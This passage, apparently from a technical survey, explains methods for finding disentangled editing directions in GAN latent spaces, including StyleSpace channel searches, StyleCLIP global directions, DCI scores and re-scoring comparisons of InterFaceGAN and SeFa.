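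According to *DiffEx* (2025), the NoiseCLR method later used the contrastive approach to find directions in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. *ELROND* (2026) instead generates several images from one prompt, traces their differences back to the vector for a word in the prompt, and separates the results with PCA or a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few active features.

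### Easy to tell apart, but still mixed

The raters' results suggest that directions can be easy to tell apart without being meaningful. In the anime generator, the reconstructor identified random directions 85 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for guessing among 128, yet the raters judged none of them meaningful. In BigGAN, random directions were easier to tell apart than coordinate axes, but the raters scored them less than a third as high.

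For example, suppose direction a adds glasses and a perpendicular direction b lengthens hair, each at a constant rate. Then (a + b)/√2 adds glasses and lengthens hair, while (a − b)/√2 adds glasses and shortens hair. A reconstructor can distinguish these mixtures and recover the shift as well as it can for a and b. LatentCLR's loss doesn't favour a and b over the mixtures either, because if a and b cause perpendicular feature changes of equal size, so do the mixtures.

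Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved more generally, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, that learning only from unlabelled data can't guarantee disentanglement unless the method and the data happen to favour it. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that two models can produce the same distribution of images from codes that are entangled with each other, so a representation that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other. Training a GAN on unlabelled photographs and then searching its latent space without labels is a way of learning only from unlabelled data.

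In *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models*, Ren, Tao and colleagues (2021) use a contrastive method that trains a small network to compare the images. They accept that the method could settle on one direction that changes factor A and another that changes A and B together, if the network can tell the two apart, but they give two reasons why this should rarely happen. First, a small network can't easily make the distinction. Second, the rate at which a step changes A or B varies across the latent space, so the mixed direction changes them in varying proportions, while a direction for A alone always changes only A.

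Ren and colleagues' experiments on simple synthetic scenes give some support to the second reason. Directions for single factors reached a contrastive loss of 0.55, against 0.73 for mixtures. When training could adjust the mixtures, their loss fell to 0.53. To test the first reason, Ren and colleagues replaced the small network with a much larger one, and the DCI score fell from 0.74 to 0.07. But the larger network also ended with a higher loss, 0.73 against 0.55, so it may have trained badly instead of using mixed directions.

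*WarpedGANSpace* (Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras, 2021) kept the reconstructor and its two losses but replaced straight directions with curved paths. Each path follows the gradient of a sum of Gaussian bumps, so its direction depends on the current code. On the harder test of faces, using Progressive GAN, the reconstructor identified 99.3 per cent of the curved paths correctly, compared with 90 per cent of Voynov and Babenko's straight directions.

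To measure selectivity, Tzelepis and colleagues took the direction most correlated with each of five attributes and scaled its correlations with identity and the five attributes to sum to 1. Voynov and Babenko's best direction for turning the head sideways scored 0.24 for turning and 0.21 for tilting the head up or down. Their best direction for tilting scored 0.25 for tilting and 0.22 for hair. Their smile direction was more selective, scoring 0.57 for smiling. However, in a StyleGAN2 example that Ren and colleagues show, a smile direction found by the same method also changed pose and skin tone.

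Averaged over the five attributes, the value for the intended attribute was 0.35 for the straight directions, 0.42 for the curved paths and 0.36 for GANSpace, which uses no reconstructor. On this generator, training straight directions to be distinguishable made them no more selective than choosing them by variance. The curved paths did somewhat better, but still mixed attributes despite near-perfect accuracy. A follow-up, *ContraCLIP* (2022), keeps the curved paths but no longer trains them to be distinguishable. Instead, the user supplies pairs of contrasting sentences, and training aligns the image changes with the difference in meaning.

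### Chest scans without an attribute classifier

Unsupervised methods suit medical images because labeling takes experts' time. In *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022) applied Voynov and Babenko's method to 246,016 slices from chest CT scans of 1,010 patients. They trained a GAN and a variational autoencoder, each with a 32-dimensional latent space, and searched for 32 or 100 directions. They used no attribute classifier in the search or the evaluation.

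They named eight directions: width, height, size, rotation, vertical position in the image, thickness, breast size and position along the body. Position along the body is the most surprising, because both models were trained only on separate two-dimensional slices. Moving along this direction changes which organs appear, as if the slice came from higher or lower in the chest. All eight directions appeared in every setup, with varying degrees of entanglement.

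The list also seems to contain a real example of the problem Ren and colleagues describe. Width, height and size are easy to tell apart, but changing size probably means changing width and height together.

Schön and colleagues left out directions so entangled that no single interpretation stood out. The first author, who had no formal training in reading medical images, named the directions by looking at animations and still images. The researchers acknowledge that more experienced evaluators might have found more interesting directions, but inspecting so many would take up the expert time that the method was meant to save.

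Schön and colleagues had no classifier to measure what else each direction changed, and no independent data for deciding when to stop training. The reconstructor's accuracy was a poor substitute for a classifier. ResNet-18 was more accurate than the smaller LeNet in every setup, yet LeNet produced more directions that were easy to interpret. This fits Ren and colleagues' argument for using a small network.

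None of the eight names refers to a disease, although the scans came from diagnosis and lung cancer screening. The models may never have learned signs of disease, because an 8-millimetre nodule would be only about three pixels wide in a slice reduced to 128 pixels across. One of the discarded directions may also have changed something clinically important that only a radiologist would have recognised.

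## Single style channels of StyleGAN

Principal components, factorized weights and directions trained to be distinguishable can all mix several attributes, because these methods have to choose axes in a space where many choices look equally good. StyleSpace already has natural axes, since each of its dimensions, called style channels, scales one feature map in StyleGAN2. Wu and colleagues therefore tested these existing axes for channels that each change a single attribute, rather than computing new directions.

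### What changing one channel does

Leaving demodulation aside, each output map of a StyleGAN2 convolution is a sum over the incoming maps:

yₖ = Σᵢ sᵢ (wₖᵢ ∗ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th incoming map, sᵢ is its style parameter, wₖᵢ is the small grid of weights that connects it to output map k, and ∗ is convolution. Raising sᵢ by δ adds δ(wₖᵢ ∗ xᵢ) to every output map, so the change is close to zero wherever xᵢ is close to zero. If xᵢ is active only around the mouth, changing sᵢ mostly affects that area. *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) derives the same relation and uses it to confine edits to one part of the face.

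Demodulation also changes the other maps slightly. Suppose that 512 incoming maps contribute equally to an output map. Doubling one style parameter raises the sum of squared weights from 512 to 515. Demodulation divides by the square root of this sum, which shrinks the other 511 contributions by 0.3 per cent. Multiplying the parameter by 20 shrinks them by 25 per cent. Karras and colleagues note that styles can amplify some maps by a factor of ten or more, so a strong edit to one channel may also slightly change the rest of its layer.

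The architecture fixes the axes of StyleSpace but not those of Z. If we rotate every code in Z and apply the opposite rotation to the first weights of the mapping network, the codes keep their distribution and the generator makes the same images. Nothing in training therefore favors one set of axes in Z over another. In StyleSpace, a rotation would mix the scales of different feature maps. The activation function between convolutions acts on each map separately, so adjusting the weights generally can't undo the mixing. It can only compensate for reordering or rescaling the channels.

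Fixed axes aren't necessarily meaningful, because training doesn't require each feature map to represent one attribute. Experiments are needed to determine whether single channels control single attributes.

### Where the 9,088 channels are

The channels of a 1024-pixel StyleGAN2 are spread very unevenly over its resolutions.

| Resolution of the layer | Channels that scale feature maps | Channels for colour output |
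|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 512 | 512 |
| 8 × 8 to 64 × 64 (four resolutions) | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| 128 × 128 | 768 | 256 |
| 256 × 256 | 384 | 128 |
| 512 × 512 | 192 | 64 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 96 | 32 |
| Total | 6,048 | 3,040 |

When Wu and colleagues made large random changes to many of the colour channels at once, the colours changed but the shapes did not. Changes at coarse resolutions mainly affected the middle of the face or car, and changes at fine resolutions affected the whole image. None of the 3,040 colour channels had a local effect in the region search described below, and the researchers left them out of their search for attributes.

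A channel's layer also limits how far its effect can spread. In *Generative Fields*, He, Henderson and Pugeault (2025) calculated how large an area of the final image one position in a feature map can influence. In a StyleGAN2 that makes 256-pixel images, the area is 251 pixels wide for an 8 × 8 map, 59 for a 32 × 32 map and 11 for a 128 × 128 map. A channel in an 8 × 8 layer can therefore turn the whole head, while one in a 128 × 128 layer can do little more than change colour and texture.

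Wu and colleagues identify a channel by its layer and its position within the layer, both counted from 0. For example, channel (3, 288) is channel 288 of layer 3, which works at a resolution of 8 × 8.

### Matching channels to regions of the image

The first of their two searches looks for channels that always affect the same part of the image. It uses a segmentation network, a model trained on labelled images to mark which pixels belong to each part, such as the hair, mouth or clothes.

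For each generated image, the search computes how strongly each cell of a 32 × 32 grid responds to a small change in each channel. This gives a gradient map G for every channel u. The segmentation network supplies a mask M for every region c. The overlap score is

OC = |(G > t) ∩ M| / |M|ᵈ

where the vertical bars count cells. The threshold t varies with the channel and the region, so that the number of cells above it equals the number in the region. Wu and colleagues set d to 2 to give small regions more weight.

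With d = 2, the score also measures how far an overlap exceeds chance, regardless of the region's size. If a region covers m of the 1,024 cells, a mask of m randomly placed cells overlaps it in m²/1,024 cells on average, and dividing by m² always gives 1/1,024. With d = 1, a random mask would score 0.49 on average for a background of 500 cells and only 0.02 for a mouth of 20.

Wu and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 images and recorded each channel's highest-scoring region in each image. A channel counts as locally active if the same region scores highest in most of the images and at least twice as often as any other. For example, a hypothetical channel for which hair scores highest in 600 images and ears in 250 would count, but one with hair in 550 and ears in 400 would not, because 550 is less than twice 400.

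| Training images | Channels that scale feature maps | Locally active | Most common regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 6,048 | 1,871 (30.9%) | clothes 34.9%, hair 21% |
| Bedrooms | 5,376 | 421 (7.8%) | bed 27.6% |
| Cars | 5,952 | 913 (15.3%) | windows 33.1%, wheels 27.3% |

Most of these channels are in the middle layers. The differences between the three generators are hard to interpret because the number of channels found depends on how finely the segmentation network divides the image and how much the scenes vary. For instance, FFHQ faces are aligned, while bedrooms have many layouts.

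The search identifies where a channel acts, but not whether a person would recognise the change as an attribute. Wu and colleagues judged that by eye, and only for the channels with the highest overlap scores in nine regions of the face. They considered 37 of the top 45 channels (five per region) meaningful, 62 of the top 90 and 103 of the top 180. The share falls from 82 to 57 per cent as the list gets longer, so the 1,871 locally active channels probably include many with no recognisable meaning. Some of the meaningful channels also have similar effects, such as changing the size of the lips.

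The researchers found 19 meaningful channels among the top 20 for eyebrows, but only six each for eyes and ears. The ear channels include separate controls for whether the ear is visible, what shape it has and whether it has an earring.

### Ranking channels by example images

The second search starts from images that share an attribute, such as faces with glasses, and looks for channels whose values are unusual in the same way in all of them.

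Each example's style parameters are first put on a common scale. If μᵖ and σᵖ are a channel's mean and standard deviation over all generated images, an example with the value s has the normalized difference

δ = (s − μᵖ) / σᵖ

The channel's relevance is the size of the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences:

θ = |μᵉ| / σᵉ

where μᵉ and σᵉ are calculated over the examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a channel has a population mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that three faces with glasses have values of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. Their differences are 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so θ = 10. A second channel has differences of 0, 2 and 4. Its mean is also 2.0, but its standard deviation is 2.0, so θ = 1.

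Dividing by the spread helps filter out attributes that merely accompany the intended one. Faces with glasses have beards more often than other faces do, so the average for a beard channel will shift. But only some of the examples have beards, which increases the spread and lowers θ. The filter isn't perfect, because θ measures how a channel varies with an attribute, not how the channel affects the image. θ also doesn't measure the size of the shift. A third channel with differences of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 would score 10 as well, although its values in these faces are quite ordinary.

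Wu and colleagues first tried the method with 1,000 examples per attribute, chosen by attribute classifiers. They removed 14 of the 40 attributes annotated in CelebA because they were rare in generated faces (such as baldness), were too subjective (such as attractiveness), or described a common or intermediate state (such as a slightly open mouth). For each of the other 26, they inspected the 30 highest-ranked channels by hand.

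At least one controlling channel was found for 16 of the 26 attributes. The top-ranked channel was correct for 14 of those 16. For sideburns the correct channel ranked second, and for hats it ranked seventh.

For glasses, the correct channels ranked first, third, fourth and sixth. All four are in layers 2 and 3, at 8 × 8 resolution, which fits the earlier finding that copying StyleGAN's coarse layers transfers glasses. Unlike copying those layers, changing one of these channels barely affects the rest of the layer.

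The 16 attributes are not all controlled separately. Black hair and blond hair share channel (12, 479), and bangs and receding hairlines share three channels. Bangs have eight channels, which Wu and colleagues say produce different hairstyles. The 16 also include earrings, although Wu and colleagues describe the only channel for earrings as entangled with gender.

A user is unlikely to have 1,000 examples, so the researchers repeated the search for sideburns, smiling and grey hair with random sets of 10, 20 and 30 examples. They counted a search as successful if a channel verified earlier appeared in the top five. When they considered only channels locally active in the relevant region, such as the mouth for smiling, more than 92 per cent of searches with 20 examples succeeded. InterFaceGAN uses far more examples.

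With fewer examples, an unrelated channel is more likely to rank high by chance. If the channels were independent and Gaussian, the best of 6,048 unrelated channels would have a θ of about 1.9 with ten examples and about 0.8 with thirty. Restricting the search to one region helps because it leaves fewer candidates. The test covered only three attributes, all from the 16 successes and all confined to a small part of the head, so it provides little evidence about an attribute such as gender, which has no single region.

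Both searches need some supervision. The first needs a segmentation network, and the second needs examples chosen by a person or a classifier. In both cases, the researchers also decided by eye which channels were meaningful.

### Ten attributes without a channel

The second search failed for ten attributes: young, chubby, high cheekbones, bags under the eyes, big nose, big lips, arched eyebrows, bushy eyebrows, brown hair and straight hair. Wu and colleagues say it failed because these attributes are correlated with others in the training photographs, such as high cheekbones with smiling and big lips with skin colour.

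Correlation can't be the whole explanation, because grey hair has its own channel, which ranked first, even though it is correlated with glasses, gender, wrinkles and beards.

The search missed existing channels for the two eyebrow attributes. The region search had already found (9, 30) for arched eyebrows and (12, 325) for bushy eyebrows, so 18 of the 26 attributes have a known channel.

The search may also have failed for brown hair. Brown lies between black and blond, which share a channel, so faces with brown hair probably have values near the population mean on that channel. Their average difference would then be close to zero, and so would θ. The researchers excluded other intermediate attributes for a similar reason. Straight hair may have the same problem if most faces have it, since the search found five channels for wavy hair.

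Smiling lifts the cheeks, so the smile channel may well raise a classifier's score for high cheekbones too. Whether the channel counts as a control for cheekbones depends on whether we regard smiling as a side effect.

"Young" seems the most likely attribute to be inherently a combination. People judge age from skin, hair and other features together. Wu and colleagues found separate channels for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, and concluded that controlling age requires several channels. In *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels*, Yan, Zhao and Shen (2023) looked for a better age channel by computing how much a small change in each channel altered an age classifier's score. They found one in layer 3 that controls wrinkles, but they too considered a single channel incomplete, because hair and eyebrows also show a person's age.

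Gender complicates this argument. It also depends on many features, including the beard, jaw and hair, yet Wu and colleagues found a single channel, (9, 6), that changes a face's apparent gender and very little else in the face. So an attribute that involves many features can still have its own channel. Whether it does may depend as much on the generator and its training photographs as on the attribute, and a search of one face generator can't separate these effects.

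### Combining several channels

Even when an attribute has its own channel, that channel may change too little of it. Wang and colleagues found that the goatee channel added only part of a goatee, because the feature map it scales is active in only part of the chin area. A larger step would strengthen the change there but would not extend it to the rest of the chin.

Their method starts with an ordinary direction, such as one from InterFaceGAN, converted into StyleSpace. It keeps only the channels of one layer that act mainly on the target region, which it identifies from gradients averaged over 10,000 images, and sets all the others to zero. For an attribute without a classifier, such as raised eyebrows, the starting direction can be the difference between the style parameters of one face with the attribute and one without it. Setting most of that difference to zero removes many of the unrelated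 differences between the two faces.

They then change the feature maps. They train replacement style parameters for the previous layer that make the chosen maps active throughout the target region and inactive elsewhere, and blend them with the original parameters, usually in equal parts. In their examples, this fills out the goatee. This edit does more than add a fixed vector in StyleSpace, because it also changes how the generator computes the maps.

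Yan and colleagues stay closer to the usual edit rule and choose the few channels in one layer with the largest average gradients. When they measured how strongly each of the 9,088 channels affected the mouth region, the top 200 accounted for 40.6 per cent of the total. These channels were on average about 30 times as strong as the rest, but the weaker channels together still made up more than half of the total, and including them made edits worse. Editing the top three channels of one layer changed the beard, while editing along the gradient in the whole space badly distorted the face.

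A gradient estimates how a small change to a channel affects the classifier's score, while θ describes which channel values tend to accompany the attribute. The gradient is therefore better evidence of an effect, but it depends on the classifier. The channels with the largest gradients for a single image often had no clear connection to the attribute, so Yan and colleagues averaged over 20 to 40 images.

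### Directions from a text description

*StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu et al., 2021) combines channels according to a short text. It uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the web. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space, where the vectors of a picture and a matching caption point in similar directions.

One of StyleCLIP's three editing methods computes a global direction, which applies to any starting image. The user supplies a target text, such as "a sports car", and a neutral one, such as "a car". The method inserts each text into a standard set of 80 sentence templates ("a bad photo of a …", "a cropped photo of a …"), encodes the sentences with CLIP, and averages the vectors for each text. The normalized difference between the two averages is the target direction in CLIP's space, Δt.

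The method also needs to know how each style channel moves an image in CLIP's space. It takes 100 style codes and generates two images from each, with channel c lowered by five standard deviations in one and raised by five in the other. The difference between the two CLIP vectors is Δi_c. The relevance of the channel is the average

R_c = E[Δi_c · Δt]

so a channel has a high relevance if it moves images in the same direction as the text. Strictly, the formula in the paper uses an image direction, which Patashnik and colleagues assume to be nearly parallel to Δt. The edit direction in StyleSpace has the value R_c for every channel where |R_c| is at least β, and zero for the rest. Measuring the channels took four hours on one graphics card. After that, each edit takes 72 milliseconds, even with a new text.

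Suppose, for illustration, that four channels have relevances of 0.20, −0.12, 0.08 and 0.03 for "grey hair". With a threshold of β = 0.10, the direction is (0.20, −0.12, 0, 0). Lowering β to 0.05 adds the third channel. In the paper's grey hair example, a high threshold changed only the hair colour, while lower thresholds also added wrinkles and changed the shape of the face.

Patashnik and colleagues describe age as a combination of grey hair, wrinkles and skin colour, and recommend a lower threshold β for editing such attributes. But lowering β also brings in related channels that the user may not want. Wrinkles belong in an edit for old age but are a side effect in an edit for grey hair, and CLIP may associate both texts with wrinkles because pictures of grey-haired people usually show older people. The user therefore has to choose the threshold by looking at the images.

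A result from another StyleCLIP method supports using one direction for all images. That method trains a network to compute a separate step in W+ for each starting image. For eight texts, such as "surprised" and "purple hair", the steps for different images had average cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.84, far higher than random directions would have. Some of this similarity may arise because the network learned to output nearly the same step for every image.

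Global directions worked less well for complex, specific targets. For "Trump", the edit produced blond hair and an open mouth but not the man's identity. Patashnik and colleagues also had less success turning tigers into wolves than into lions. In side-by-side pictures for gender, grey hair and lipstick, their edits looked very similar to those made with Wu and colleagues' single channels. This comparison covers only attributes for which a single channel was already known, so it doesn't show how the methods compare on age.

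StyleCLIP doesn't need an attribute classifier or example images, but it still relies on labels, namely the captions used to train CLIP. Its results also depend on the wording of the neutral text. *Robust Text-driven Image Editing Method that Adaptively Explores Directions in Latent Spaces of StyleGAN and CLIP* (2023) lists the need to supply a neutral text as a limitation.

StyleCLIP also measures each channel separately and assumes that the effects add up when it changes many at once. *StyleMC* (2021) avoids this assumption by training all the channel values together. It adjusts one direction until a batch of 128 edited images matches the text, with a penalty for changing the person's identity. But it requires new training for every new text.

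### Later searches for channels

Most of these searches can find an attribute only if the generator happens to have learned it. *Explaining in Style* (2021) instead includes the output of an existing image classifier in the generator's code during training, so that StyleSpace is more likely to represent whatever the classifier responds to. It then searches for the channels that affect the classifier's decision. The method edits images in order to explain the classifier.

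*Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them* (Simsar, Kocasari et al., 2022) addresses the opposite problem, that many channels do nearly the same thing. Several hundred affect the hair, for example. The method changes each channel in a set of random images, records where the image changes, and groups channels with similar patterns of change. It then selects a few channels, favouring those that resemble many others and those from groups not yet represented.

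The method gives each channel a reward for how much it changes the image. It scores each group by log(1 + the sum of its selected rewards) and adds up the group scores, which favours channels from new groups. Suppose one group has channels with rewards of 5 and 4, and another has a channel with a reward of 3. Choosing both channels from the first group scores log 10, or 2.3. Choosing the 5 and the 3 scores log 6 + log 4, or 3.2, so the method prefers the 3 from the new group to the 4.

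The method uses no attribute labels, though for faces it uses a segmentation model to sort the groups of channels by region. Because it groups channels by where they change the image, it may put channels that change hair colour in the same group as channels that change hair shape.

Searching channels by hand is still practical for some subjects. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) changed individual channels, compared the images, and found channels that open a monkey's mouth or change its gaze direction, its eye size or the shape of the top of its head.

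The most recent work, *GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026), uses style channels to control a diffusion model, which can reproduce real photographs more faithfully than StyleGAN2. It starts with the groups of channels found by the method of Simsar and colleagues, and a vision-language model (or a person) discards those with no clear meaning. For each remaining channel, StyleGAN2 generates pairs of images that differ only in that channel. A separate network then learns to produce the same change in the diffusion model's internal features.

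Sun and colleagues report better image quality and more selective edits than the methods they compared theirs with. But the training pairs determine what each control does, so if a style channel changes two attributes at once, the diffusion model will learn to change both.

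## How disentanglement is measured and how the methods compare

The evidence for selectivity so far has consisted of pictures, raters' answers, correlations and classifier scores. These measures are not interchangeable, because some evaluate the coordinate axes of a whole latent space and others evaluate the effects of one edit. A space with poor axes can still contain excellent directions.

### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

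Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, defined three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). To compute them, we need to know the true factors behind each image, such as the angle and colour of a computer-drawn teapot. For each factor, we train a regressor to predict its value from the latent code, and record how important each dimension of the code is to the prediction. With a linear regressor, the importance Rᵢⱼ of dimension i for factor j is the absolute value of its weight.

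Disentanglement describes how far each dimension specialises in one factor. The share of dimension i's importance that goes to factor j is Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ. With K factors, the score of dimension i is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

A dimension's score is 1 if the dimension matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is the average of these scores, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance, so unused dimensions hardly count.

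Completeness reverses the roles. If Qᵢⱼ is the share of factor j's importance that comes from dimension i, and the code has N dimensions, then

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log_N Qᵢⱼ

This is 1 if only one dimension contributes to predicting factor j. Informativeness is how well the regressors predict the factors. Eastwood and Williams measured it as an error, so lower is better, but the StyleGAN results below use accuracy.

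The disentanglement score depends on the list of factors. A dimension with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 among three factors scores 0.42. If we add 28 factors unrelated to this dimension, its shares stay the same, but its score rises to 0.81 because the base of the logarithm goes from 3 to 31.

The disentanglement score also depends on the choice of regressor. On teapot images, Eastwood and Williams measured a score of 0.67 for a variational autoencoder's code with a sparse linear regressor and 0.86 for the same code with a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

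DCI also measures how latent dimensions predict attributes, which can differ from how editing them changes the image. StyleGAN2 computes all 9,088 style channels from the same 512 numbers in w, so many channels vary together. A channel may help predict lipstick only because it varies with another channel that controls lipstick, in which case changing the first channel alone might not affect the lips.

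### Scores for Z, W and StyleSpace

Wu and colleagues applied DCI to a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ faces, using attribute classifiers in place of known factors. They generated 500,000 faces and kept the 31 CelebA attributes that were positive in more than 5 per cent of the faces and negative in more than 5 per cent. For each attribute, they took the 2 per cent of faces at each extreme, trained the regressors on half of these faces and tested them on the other half.

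Wu and colleagues had to test W+ separately, because it contains nothing that W doesn't when every layer receives the same w. They gave each of the 18 layers an independently drawn vector instead. The resulting faces looked less natural, and only 25 attributes were common enough to use.

| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
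| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| W+ (separate images) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| S (same images as W+) | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The scores are easier to picture if we convert them back from logarithms. A dimension with score Dᵢ is as mixed as one that matters equally for K^(1 − Dᵢ) attributes. On average, that is about 11 attributes for a dimension of Z, 5 for W and 2.4 for S. Converting completeness the same way gives about 138 dimensions per attribute in Z, 15 in W and 3 in S. This also removes an advantage S gets from having more dimensions, since an attribute shared equally among ten dimensions has a completeness of 0.63 in a space of 512 dimensions but 0.75 in a space of 9,088.

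The score for S fell from 0.75 to 0.63 when the images changed. Reducing the attributes from 31 to 25 would alone lower it only to about 0.73, so most of the drop must come from the mixed faces or from which attributes were lost. The total drop of 0.12 is larger than the 0.09 gap between S and W+. Comparing S with W+ is still fair because both scores come from the same images, but scores from different studies are not comparable.

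### Why a low score in Z doesn't condemn its directions

DCI scores depend on the coordinate axes, which are arbitrary in Z. Suppose a generator has two latent coordinates, and one attribute depends on z₁ + z₂ while another depends on z₁ − z₂. Both coordinates matter equally for both attributes, so disentanglement and completeness are 0. Rotating the codes by 45 degrees and adjusting the generator's first weights to match leaves the images unchanged. Each attribute now depends on a single coordinate, so both scores rise to 1. Editing along the best directions gives identical results in the two generators.

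With 512 dimensions, there is no reason to expect an attribute's direction to lie near any axis. If importance is the size of a linear weight, a randomly oriented direction has a completeness of only about 0.05, even if the attribute is perfectly linear in the code and independent of every other attribute. The scores of 0.31 and 0.21 therefore can't be used to judge the best directions in Z. Eastwood and Williams acknowledge this limitation. They consider informativeness valid, but not the other two scores, when the data determine the factors only up to a rotation.

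Informativeness is therefore more useful for comparing Z and W. A linear regressor predicts equally well after any rotation, so the rise from 0.72 in Z to 0.97 in W suggests that attributes are easier to read from W. (Decision trees split one coordinate at a time, so a rotation can affect their accuracy.) This agrees with the finding that linear boundaries fit better in W.

The score of 0.54 for W doesn't rate the directions people use there, because it measures single coordinates, and a classifier normal or a principal component combines many. Choi and colleagues raised a DCI score by rotating GANSpace's components within the same subspace, which shows that the score depends on the choice of axes. In StyleSpace, people edit single coordinates, so the score does rate the directions they use.

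To compare Z with W for editing, we need to choose good directions in each and measure their effects. Shen and colleagues did this with InterFaceGAN's directions in the original StyleGAN and found smaller side effects in W than in Z.

### Re-scoring, row by row

They used re-scoring, which moves a set of codes along a direction and averages the change in each classifier's score. For direction nᵢ and classifier fⱼ, the result is

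Δᵢⱼ = E[fⱼ(G(z + αnᵢ)) − fⱼ(G(z))]

When i = j, this is the intended effect. The other entries are side effects.

Shen and Zhou published re-scoring results for InterFaceGAN and SeFa on the same Progressive GAN, using 2,000 generated faces. Each cell below lists the InterFaceGAN result first and the SeFa result second. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the total size of the four side effects divided by the intended effect.

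| Direction | Pose | Gender | Age | Glasses | Smile | Side effects per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.53, 0.51 | −0.06, −0.11 | −0.09, −0.07 | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Gender | −0.02, 0.02 | 0.59, 0.55 | 0.20, 0.46 | 0.08, 0.09 | −0.07, −0.13 | 0.6, 1.3 |
| Age | −0.03, −0.07 | 0.35, −0.25 | 0.50, 0.34 | 0.08, 0.10 | −0.03, 0.10 | 1.0, 1.5 |
| Glasses | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.37, 0.55 | 0.19, 0.46 | 0.24, 0.09 | 0.00, −0.13 | 2.4, 12.9 |
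| Smile | −0.01, 0.03 | −0.07, −0.03 | 0.03, 0.15 | −0.01, −0.16 | 0.60, 0.42 | 0.2, 0.9 |

InterFaceGAN and SeFa do about equally well on pose. For smiling, InterFaceGAN has a stronger effect and barely changes anything else, while SeFa's direction also makes faces look older and removes some glasses.

The InterFaceGAN and SeFa gender directions have similar effects on gender but not on age. InterFaceGAN's raises the gender score by 0.59 and the age score by 0.20, about a third as much. SeFa's raises the gender score by 0.55 and the age score by 0.46, so it changes age almost as much as gender.

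SeFa's gender direction makes faces older and more male, while its age direction makes them older and more female. Written as (gender, age), the changes in score are (0.55, 0.46) for the gender direction and (−0.25, 0.34) for the age direction. These vectors are 86 degrees apart, so SeFa seems to have found the right plane for the two attributes but axes that mix them, as principal components can.

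If the scores change linearly with the edits, a user can separate age from gender by combining SeFa's edits. Adding 0.45 of the gender edit to the full age edit should raise the age score by 0.55 and leave the gender score almost unchanged. But choosing the 0.45 requires classifier scores, which an unsupervised search is meant to avoid.

Eyeglasses remain the hardest case. InterFaceGAN's glasses direction moves the gender score by 0.37 and the glasses score by only 0.24. The effect on glasses may be weak partly because few of these faces have them, so a typical code starts far from the point where glasses appear.

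SeFa's row for glasses is identical to its row for gender, but Shen and Zhou write that *age* and eyeglasses share one SeFa direction, so either the text or the table must be wrong. SeFa's age direction raises the glasses score slightly more than the direction listed for glasses does, and moving backwards along its smile direction should raise the score by about 0.16, if the effect is linear.

### Predicting the side effects from cosines

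If attribute scores are linear in the latent code, an edit's side effect on another attribute should equal the cosine between the two directions times the effect of an equal step along that other attribute's own direction. We can test this by combining InterFaceGAN's published cosines with its re-scoring results.

| Edit | Score that changes | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Age | 0.25 | 0.20 |
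| Gender | Glasses | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Age | Gender | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Age | Glasses | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Glasses | Gender | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Glasses | Age | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The predictions are off by at most 0.06. This is good evidence for the linear model in this generator, because the cosines come from boundaries fitted to unedited faces and the measurements come from edited ones.

The model also explains why editing age barely changes glasses, whereas editing glasses changes age a good deal. The cosine between the two directions is 0.38 in both cases, and the results differ mainly because the age score responds about twice as strongly to a step of a given length as the glasses score does. Shen and colleagues, who noticed the asymmetry, took it as extra information about how the attributes are entangled.

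Re-scoring has several limitations. It covers only attributes that have a classifier, so it would miss a change of background. It averages signed changes, so an edit that makes half the faces older and half younger can appear to leave age unchanged. Its results also depend on the step length. Finally, scores level off near "certainly yes", so a strong effect can barely change them.

The comparison also favours InterFaceGAN in one way. Shen and Zhou scored the edits with a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA, following InterFaceGAN's recipe. InterFaceGAN learned its directions from the output of such a classifier, so it benefits from any mistakes the two classifiers share. However, the table covers InterFaceGAN's directions without projection, and projecting out gender and age would probably have removed most of the side effects of its glasses direction.

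### SeFa against GANSpace

Shen and Zhou also compared SeFa with GANSpace on a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, but gave only one re-scoring number for each method, 0.38 for SeFa and 0.33 for GANSpace. They treat the higher number as better, so it probably averages the intended effects. If so, it measures how strong the edits are, not how selective, and a longer step for GANSpace might have closed the gap.

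In a user study on 2,000 edits, people chose SeFa over GANSpace 59 per cent of the time when judging which method changed a given attribute "more adequately". If the judgements were independent, chance would almost never produce such a difference, but the paper doesn't say how many people took part or which attributes they judged. It is also unclear from the wording whether they preferred the stronger edit or the cleaner one. In the example pictures, SeFa's pose edit preserved identity and skin colour better. Image quality was nearly the same, with Fréchet inception distances of 7.36 for SeFa and 7.43 for GANSpace.

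### Attribute Dependency

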